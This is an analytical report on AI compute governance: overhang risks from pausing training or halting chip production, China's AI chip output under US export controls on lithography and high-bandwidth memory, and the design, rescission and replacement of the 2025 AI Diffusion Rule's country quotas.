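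A halt has its own overhang problem, because researchers could keep improving algorithms. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year (a slower rate than any in the range Barnett cites), the 40 million H100-equivalents left in 2029 could do the work of 320 million using 2026 methods. Developers could apply each improvement to their existing chips as it came, so most of this gain would accumulate unseen only if governments also paused training. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause on training, argues in *Implementing a Pause internationally* that if the pause lasted many years, governments would at some point have to stop hardware from improving too.

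The two overhangs are asymmetric because algorithms would also improve under a per-run cap. When the cap ended, developers would have both better algorithms and several times as many chips to run them on.

Knaan Harpaz proposes dealing with the overhang problem by letting production resume gradually. Governments could also raise a per-run cap gradually, but a state that abandoned the cap could immediately use the chips it had accumulated. After abandoning a production halt, it would first have to make those chips. If the factories were still intact, this might not take long. At the 2026 rate, world production would add 33 million H100-equivalents in the first year, nearly doubling the stock left in 2029. Restarting might take longer after a long halt, since much of the expertise needed to run a fab exists only in teams that would have broken up.

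Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear example in several hundred graphs of technical progress. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during that time, and once private buyers could get them, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to its earlier trend. There is also no sign of an overhang in alcohol consumption, since Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it.

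Heninger suggests several reasons. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as they did with recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields. When a ban hits the main customer for an input such as engines or chips, progress in that input also tends to slow.

The last reason may not apply to a per-run cap on AI. Jet engines kept improving because airlines and air forces wanted them, regardless of what happened to racing cars. Chips would likewise have plenty of buyers, because training frontier models takes well under half of the world's AI computing capacity. A per-run cap therefore resembles the land speed case more than it resembles most of the other cases Heninger examined. A halt on chip production would avoid that kind of overhang because it would stop the supply of new chips.

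### What a halt would cost

Proponents generally acknowledge that a halt would do economic harm. Knaan Harpaz expects it to cost trillions of dollars and probably cause a recession, noting that AI investment supplied between 20% and 40% of US economic growth in 2025. A halt would also disrupt weather forecasting, medical imaging and scientific computing. MIRI's notes describe the lost value of ordinary AI services as the main drawback of a ban. Krueger is less concerned, arguing that the main thing consumers would lose is AI itself, because phones and laptops have improved little in the past decade.

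Knaan Harpaz replies that existing chips would continue to handle current work. However, at an annual failure rate of 9%, they would lose about a quarter of their capacity in three years, while demand would probably keep rising. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU rental prices had already risen about 30% that year, even though factories were producing more chips than ever.

The halt would also have no fixed end. Knaan Harpaz suggests resuming production only when researchers understand models well enough to guarantee how they will behave, can make safety training hard to remove, and can rely on international monitoring. Harpaz is tentative about these conditions and much more confident that production should stop. Companies would have to decide whether to maintain idle factories for years without knowing if they would ever reopen.

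### Halting alone

The United States and its allies could stop most of the world's production without China's agreement, because nearly all AI chips pass through TSMC, though Huawei's separate supply chain would continue. Knaan Harpaz thinks China might accept a mutual halt, since its leaders fear losing control and a country that is behind in a race gains from freezing it. But China would also be agreeing to stay at roughly a seventh of the US level. Knaan Harpaz concedes that if China refused and raced ahead, the result could be a strategic disadvantage with no gain in safety, which might strengthen the case for confrontation, even military confrontation.

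If only the United States halted production, how soon this put it at a disadvantage would depend on Huawei's output. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Huawei sold chips equal to about 530,000 H100s in 2025. If a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents were divided according to each country's share of the capacity added since 2022, the United States would have about 38 million and China about 5 million. At its 2025 rate, Huawei would make little more than enough chips to replace those in China's stock that failed each year. If its output instead doubled every year from 2025 while US production stayed at zero, China's stock would overtake the American one during 2030.

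## China's chip output under controls on equipment and memory

How fast Huawei could expand depends largely on existing export controls. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the United States also restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Governments have not yet tried capping AI chip production, so these controls are the nearest real test of limiting a country's output through supply-chain chokepoints.

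The US limits on chip sales are meant to secure strategic advantage, not safety. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes their goal as maximizing the American lead in AI by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale. China never agreed to the controls. It responded partly by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). In trade talks, it also asked the US to loosen the HBM rules. A cap that China had signed would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could enter its factories.

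### What each control denies

The lithography controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can't print the finest features in one exposure. SMIC prints them in several exposures instead, which takes more machine time and gives more chances for error. Its best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process before 2030. (TSMC plans to start production on a 1.6-nanometer process by 2028.)

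Poorer equipment also lowers yield, and large AI chips suffer most. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two 665 mm² dies, and the formula gives a yield of about 18% for dies of that size. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two 400 mm² dies, for which the formula gives 35%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason, even though each chip then does less arithmetic.

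On December 2, 2024, the US Commerce Department announced a ban on selling advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China and required full compliance by December 31. The United States also restricts some of the machines for making HBM, including a Korean company's equipment for bonding the stacked memory layers. However, Patel and colleagues found that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could still buy leading Japanese equipment for the vertical wiring that connects those layers.

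The US also bars Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made abroad. Huawei got around this rule by ordering through another company, and TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies before the scheme was discovered.

### How many chips Huawei has made

Estimates of Huawei's output for the same year differ by a factor of four. Patel and colleagues estimate it from the supply of parts, using SMIC's wafers and yields, the dies from TSMC and the stock of HBM. McGuire cites a much lower figure from the US Commerce Department, which covers all Chinese AI chips, and another figure from people familiar with Huawei's plans.

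| Year | Ascend chips | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | US Commerce Department |
| 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000, from CXMT's HBM alone | Patel and colleagues |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |

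The two high figures for 2025 are not independent, because Epoch AI builds its Huawei sales data from other analysts' estimates. McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. That looks like a mix-up, since Patel and colleagues give nearly the same range for the number of chips CXMT's memory could support in 2026.

Epoch AI modeled 2026 output separately for each source of memory. It attributes 750,000 chips to a version of the Ascend 950 that uses no HBM, 430,000 to older foreign HBM, 240,000 to Chinese HBM and 80,000 to HBM smuggled in 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They were about right on Chinese HBM, but they expected the foreign stockpile to run out sooner and thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models.

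Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents, up from about 530,000 in 2025. Computing capacity grew more slowly than the number of chips because the Ascend 950 is only about half as fast as an H100. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly 25 times as much as Huawei.

Estimates of wafer output differ just as much. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. Reuters, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported in February 2026 that all of China made fewer than 20,000 (presumably also a month). Nikkei's sources may have been counting the wafers SMIC finished rather than the number its machines could process. They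 said China was aiming for 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has since started 7-nanometer production and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

### Why memory is the tightest constraint

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis think HBM limits Huawei's output more than anything else. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) points instead to a shortage of logic wafers.

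A rough calculation suggests that memory is a tighter limit than logic, at least for Huawei. About 140 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer. If 35% work, a wafer supplies about 50 good dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would then need about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month, which is roughly a fifth of even Nikkei's low figure for China's output. Logic could still be the tighter limit for smaller designers with less claim on SMIC's capacity, or for the version of the Ascend 950 that needs no HBM.

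Prices also suggest that memory is limiting China's AI chip output. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose. HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. When Beijing asked for relief in the trade talks, it asked for HBM, not for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

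### Stockpiles and slow allies

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the control on it took effect, including 11.4 million from Samsung. About 7 million stacks arrived in the month between the control's announcement and its enforcement. At eight stacks per chip, that month's deliveries were enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei made in 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the control would take almost two years to have its full effect.

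Chinese chipmakers also stockpiled equipment. When the United States tightens its rules, it usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies, expecting their own governments to act. Patel and colleagues found that those governments often follow six months later or not at all, and that Chinese factories use the interval to order years' worth of machines, as CXMT did in 2024. Some equipment was never restricted. As of 2025, ASML could still sell China a DUV model capable of making 7-nanometer chips, even for certain SMIC plants.

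Smuggling of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into China continued after the HBM control took effect, but the amount is unknown. Epoch AI estimated it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls its estimate highly speculative.

### Domestic memory and lithography

CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, by the end of 2026. Popa reports that only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and that CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation in tests. Matching SK Hynix's yield would roughly triple CXMT's output from the same number of wafers. As of late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM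 in its own products. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high.

Huawei has also designed a version of the Ascend 950 that doesn't need HBM, which is in short supply. This version probably uses memory closer to the kind in phones, with half the bandwidth of the 910C's. Huawei intends it for the stage of inference in which a model processes the prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data from memory. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which handles the stage in which the model generates its answer.

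Lithography will take longer to replace. Epoch AI doubts that China's effort to build its own advanced machines will succeed before 2030. In the meantime, Huawei plans to stack one logic die on top of another, which packs more transistors into the same area without printing smaller features. It is starting with small phone chips, because both dies in a stack have to work. With the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from phone-sized dies would be good, but only 1% or 2% of those made from 800 mm² dies. Huawei's first stacked Ascend AI chip is due in 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the machines used to bond the dies, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

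### Larger clusters of weaker chips

Huawei also compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and has the computing power of about 290 H100s, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips and has the computing power of about 180 H100s. A Huawei system of 8,192 chips is due at the end of 2026, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes one of 15,488. Adding up the chips' computing power overstates the performance of these larger systems, because data crossing them has to pass through shared links that may be congested. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed.

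The best physical evidence of what Huawei has built comes from its data center at Horinger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) uses the number and size of the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that the power of the computers inside. Four buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment, and three of them appear to be running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower, and in another, the fans appear to be turning.

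Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings as they opened. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). If this is right, one site holds more than half as many chips as the Commerce Department expected all of China to make in 2025, which suggests the department's figure was too low.

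Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, but if Huawei could run the whole site as one cluster at 40% of peak speed, it would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. Limiting a country's total chip output doesn't prevent large training runs if a company can put a tenth of its best chips in one place.

It is less clear whether Ascend chips are good enough for such runs. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei says it has since trained a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on Ascend 910Bs, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026).

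Inference has moved to Huawei's chips more easily than training has. The South China Morning Post reported that when DeepSeek released its V4 model, Huawei said it had adapted its whole line of large Ascend systems to run it. DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes plans for a data center with at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. The site would use half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but would be only about as powerful as Horinger.

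### Do the controls hold China back or push it forward?

McGuire argues that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls work. Patel and colleagues tried to measure the effect, and estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the dies it could obtain. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is less than a third of that. This comparison reflects only the HBM control. Without any controls, Chinese companies would have bought many more chips from Nvidia, and Huawei might have had fewer customers.

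Others argue that the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes US sanctions as giving SMIC a captive market, and the company's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), the state newspaper Global Times reported industry observers' view that China's shift to domestic chips is now irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, the case for relaxing the rules is weaker, because China would keep replacing foreign chips anyway.

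It is hard to say how much of this investment the controls caused. Patel and colleagues think Beijing wanted its own supply chain regardless, much as it built up its own internet companies. Hsiao (2026) notes in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that the recent success is mostly in older kinds of chips and that China has not closed the gap in lithography or high-end measuring equipment.

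Both sides can be right about different periods. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026. If its output had doubled every year from 2025, it would have reached 4.2 million in 2028. But the ratio of Nvidia's usable HBM to Huawei's domestic supply falls from 73 in 2026 to 11 in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

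### How long a cap based on chokepoints could last

If a country refused to cooperate, a cap that relied on HBM might therefore work well for about four years, from when the stockpile runs out in 2026 until Chinese memory makers reach large volumes around 2030. Lithography should remain a chokepoint for longer, but it is a poor basis for a cap because denying EUV machines limits how many transistors SMIC can fit on a chip but not how many wafers it can process. A country with enough memory and electricity can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

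Export controls can also succeed more easily than a cap could. They succeed as long as the United States stays well ahead, and Nvidia's growth accounts for much of that lead. Under a cap, Nvidia's output would stop growing, and every chip made outside the agreement would count against the total. If a cap froze Nvidia's output at its 2026 level, Huawei's 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 would equal between half and four-fifths of it. The agreement would probably not last until 2030 without China in it.

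The details of the rules also matter. A cap announced a month before it took effect could let buyers stock up for a year, as the HBM control did. A count of HBM stacks would miss the Ascend 950s that don't use HBM, which make up half of Huawei's estimated production in 2026.

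## The 2025 US quotas on AI chips for each country

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. These export rules applied far beyond China, capping how much AI computing power most countries could import from 2025 to 2027. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas were never applied.

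The official notice, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), justifies the rule on the grounds that advanced AI models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also states that the same models could bring large benefits if vetted operators ran them under secure conditions. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, adds that the United States could not watch every data center in the world, so it would reduce the number of spare chips that might reach China.

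### Three groups of countries

The rule put 18 allies in a top group with almost unrestricted access: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bottom group contained Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, for which officials would normally refuse a license. All other countries were in the middle group, including Switzerland, Poland, India, Saudi Arabia and Yemen.

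Each middle-group country had the same quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), regardless of its population or plans, so India could import no more than Malta. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets this quota as a single total for all three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, would generally approve license applications until a country had used up its quota, then refuse them. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the quota.

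A company could not easily reserve part of a quota for later, because it had to submit a purchase order with its application and licenses generally lasted one year. CSIS still expected governments to start deciding which of their companies bought chips, because access was first come, first served.

A government could raise its country's quota by up to 100%, to a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP, by giving the US government formal assurances. The regulation does not list the assurances required.

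### What 790 million TPP would buy

At 15,840 TPP for each H100, the quota converts as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A doubled quota would have allowed about 100,000. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s would have cost roughly $1.25 billion.

The quota would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved, falling from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 GB300s, according to CSIS. CSIS argues that the quota itself would have shrunk, which is a little misleading because 13,000 GB300s have the same total processing performance as 50,000 H100s. However, each country's share of the world's computing would have shrunk. A full quota equaled about 0.25% of the capacity that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, and would equal 0.09% of the world's stock if that reaches 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

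According to CSIS, the aim was to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule placed at training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The quota alone could not have done that, because a country that put all 50,000 H100s in one cluster and ran them at 40% of peak speed could have completed such a run in 58 days. The rule therefore also controlled the most advanced closed models, including by requiring a license to export their weights.

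The quota also left out weaker chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that Nvidia's H20 fell below the performance threshold, so it did not count toward the quota. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its high memory bandwidth makes it useful for inference, so a country could have kept adding inference capacity after its quota ran out.

### Separate limits for approved companies

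A country could hold more chips than its national quota, because companies that passed a US security review had their own allowances. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that once BIS approved a company, the company's purchases would no longer count against its host country's quota.

BIS offered companies from any country outside the embargoed group a "national" approval, which was valid in one country at a time. The limits for approved companies rose every quarter until 2027.

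| Date | Limit per company in each country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Three approved companies in one country could together have held 960,000 H100s by 2027, 19 times the basic national quota. A company could replace chips that broke or that it sold, because those did not count against its limit.

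Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply instead for "universal" approval, which let them build in most of the world without a license for each shipment. Their limits were shares of the total AI computing power they owned:

- They could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- They could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.
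- US companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

Google, for example, owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them counted, it could have put 350,000 in Malaysia and 1.25 million across the middle group, while keeping at least 2.5 million in the United States. A Malaysian company with national approval could have had only 100,000 in Malaysia at that point. These numbers support CSIS's conclusion that the rule would have steered middle-group countries toward American cloud companies.

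Because the limits were percentages, a company that doubled its chips at home could also have doubled them abroad. Neither these limits nor the national quotas restricted how many chips the world produced or how many the United States held, so a chip that the rule kept out of Malaysia could go to Texas instead.

The percentages required little change from the industry as a whole. CSIS cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than half of AI data center capacity was already in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in the United States and the allied group. The limits mattered more to companies with unusual plans, such as Oracle, which intended to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. CSIS thought this investment would probably take Oracle over the 7% limit.

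### The exemption for small orders

A buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification. Exporters also had to notify BIS before any single shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The limit applied to each ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

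These orders did not count toward the national quota. Ten unrelated companies buying 1,700 H100s a year could have imported 51,000 in three years, as many as the quota allowed all other buyers combined. The exemption would have spared universities and ordinary businesses a license application, but it also gave smugglers a reason to set up companies that only looked unrelated.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asks the government to lower the size limit for chip orders that are exempt from review. It notes that any buyer could place an order of about $40 million without review.

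### Enforcement through American suppliers

The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions. Even in allied countries, a buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies outside the group without permission. The exception for allies also depended on where a company's ultimate parent was based, so the German subsidiary of a Polish company could not have used it.

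US export controls could apply to chips that never entered the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls cover a chip made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the main equipment in the plant that made it is such a product. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and sent straight to India would therefore have needed US permission. Because nearly all advanced AI chips depended on American designs, tools or both, the United States could impose quotas on more than a hundred countries without a treaty.

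That power would have weakened if buyers had found another supplier. CSIS judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, and Shilov reported that Huawei shelved its plans for global AI chip sales in 2026.

Because a license controls only the sale of chips, the rule relied on approved companies to keep track of the chips at large sites afterward. These companies had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, open their records and buildings to inspection, and report thefts within 30 days. Companies with universal approval had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data center and 60 days' before moving chips between countries. Those with national approval also had to list their customers.

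Applicants for national approval had to show that they had a way to prove their chips had not left the country. One method suggested in the rule is to time signals between the chips and secure servers nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that a chip is within a certain distance of the server.

Each data center also needed an annual security certificate from an outside assessor, among many other safeguards. The main penalty was losing approval, and with it the right to buy more chips. This would have been a serious threat to a company that expected to keep expanding, but less so to one that already had the chips it wanted.

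Approved companies needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and the allied countries, but they could still rent out computing for inference and sell access to models. A bank in Brazil could therefore have kept using an American AI service after Brazil's quota ran out, though a Brazilian company hoping to compete with that service would have struggled to buy the chips.

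### Objections and support

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia called it misguided and said it would do nothing for US security and would control technology already common in gaming PCs. Nvidia had an obvious interest, since it sold most of the chips in question. Its point about gaming was weak because the rule had a license exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, objected that the government had rushed out a major change days before a presidential transition without meaningful input from industry. It warned that American companies would lose markets to foreign competitors. Its members would have suffered much of that loss, though in 2025 they could probably have sold many of the chips elsewhere, because demand exceeded supply.

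The European Commission objected that the quotas divided the EU, since only ten of its 27 members were in the top group. It argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to be particularly bitter, since they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

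Countries with big data center plans had more at stake. CSIS identified Malaysia as the hardest hit. Its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3,500 MW in 2027. The basic quota of 50,000 H100s would have used roughly 70 to 90 MW, including cooling, which is less than 3% of the 2027 capacity. To fill the rest, Malaysian developers would have had to win approval themselves or lease their buildings to American companies that had it. Washington did have some reason to worry about Malaysia, because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 MW there by 2027.

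Some critics thought the quotas would backfire. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a two-tier world order that was very unlikely to work and might produce the opposite of what Washington wanted. CSIS worried that middle-group countries would accept the quotas at first, but gradually invest in their own chips and in open models, many of them Chinese, because they resented depending on American goodwill.

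Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, "strongly" supported the rule. It argued that Chinese companies were obtaining banned chips through shell companies in third countries, and that only a worldwide license requirement would stop this. It cited a Singapore case in which prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips. Anthropic also wanted more money for BIS, and suggested letting countries earn a larger quota by aligning their export controls with America's and acting against smuggling.

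Its other argument was that there were not enough chips and power equipment to build quickly both at home and abroad, so limits on foreign sites would keep construction in the United States. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, would have gained from this too. Anthropic said in its comment that a shortage of chips was limiting the computing available to American laboratories. Quotas abroad would have left more chips for those laboratories.

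Anthropic warned that any delay would let Chinese companies stockpile chips. Its best figures are for a different chip, the H20, of which Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million before the US restricted it in April 2025. Still, the rush to buy high-bandwidth memory before the 2024 controls suggests the risk was real.

### Rescission before the quotas took effect

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and told its officials not to enforce it. CSIS had thought it more likely than not that the new administration would keep and expand the rule.

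The rule was still legally in place a year later, when GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also ruled that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, so it provides no evidence about whether national quotas work. Nobody knows how many buyers would have abused the small-order exemption, how many governments would have given assurances to double their quotas, or whether fewer chips would have reached China. The critics' prediction that countries would move away from American suppliers is also untested, because such a slow change could hardly have shown up during the four months of waiting.

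The rule shows how a government could design a quota. Officials chose a unit, wrote a quarterly schedule, defined who counted as the buyer and set up a public page to track each country's total. The proposals for production quotas have much less of this detail. The rule also shows how fragile a quota is when one government imposes it alone, since Washington didn't need other countries' consent to create the limits or to drop them.

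### The 2026 draft

The Commerce Department had promised a simpler replacement. It sent a draft to other agencies in late February 2026, and on March 5 Alper and Nellis described its contents for Reuters, based on a document they had seen. The draft's conditions depended on the size of an installation and, as far as the two reporters described, it did not set a maximum for any country.

| Size of installation | Conditions under discussion |
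|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possibly visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Possibly investment in US AI data centers, or security guarantees |

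Close allies would no longer have been exempt. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the rule could help stop chips from being diverted to China, but worried that such broad requirements were meant to give Washington leverage over its allies. The department's description was consistent with his concern, since it said it wanted to follow the model of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had agreed to invest in the United States.

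If the draft counted chips instead of TPP, its 200,000-chip threshold would have treated a GB300 the same as an H100, although 200,000 GB300s match about 760,000 H100s by CSIS's conversion. The software condition for small installations was more unusual, because it would have limited how buyers could connect their chips as well as how many they could buy.

The department withdrew the draft on March 13, 2026. An unnamed US official told Freifeld, also of Reuters, that it "was always a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreements within the administration. Three days later, the department invited American companies to propose packages of AI technology for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes this as part of a shift toward promoting American systems abroad while reviewing chip sales more closely.

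The Commerce Department formally repealed the rule in November 2026, according to an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Its replacement took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the department restored the older license requirements and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Malaysia no longer faces a quota of 50,000 H100s, but Malaysian companies need a license that their American competitors there can avoid.

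## US limits on how many AI chips Chinese companies may use

The AI Diffusion Rule gave China no quota, because the United States already banned sales of advanced AI chips there. Those controls, which began in October 2022, barred American companies from selling China chips above a certain performance but did not limit how many weaker chips they could sell. The weaker chips included Nvidia's H20, which the United States also restricted in April 2025.

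US policy has since moved toward limiting quantities. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100 but has more memory. The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China* puts the H200's performance at roughly six times the H20's. Officials then had to decide how many H200s China could have.

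### The rolling technical threshold

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that earlier controls had focused too much on particular chips and too little on China's total computing power (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and proposed limiting both the quality and the quantity of chips.

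The limit on quality was a "rolling technical threshold". Each year, US intelligence agencies would assess the best AI chip that China could make in commercially relevant numbers. American companies could then sell China chips that were at most marginally better, judged by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. The threshold would rise only when Chinese chipmakers improved. If the rule instead let China buy, say, America's fourth-best chip, every new Nvidia generation would entitle China to a better chip.

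The H200 would probably have failed this test. Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the H200 is about a third faster. Moolenaar did not say how large an improvement would count as marginal.

The limit on quantity would cap China's total computing power at 10% of the US total, counting both the chips China makes and those it buys. BIS could refuse any sale that would take China over the limit. Moolenaar's figures put China far below it, but they cover only chips made or deployed in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates, in H100-equivalents, give a much higher ratio of Chinese to US computing power.

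| Basis of comparison | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar's figures for 2025, in chips | 200,000 | 14 million | 1.4% |
| Capacity by owner, end of 2025 | 1.12 million | 14.2 million | 8% |
| Capacity by owner, plus chips smuggled into China | 1.78 million | 14.2 million | 13% |
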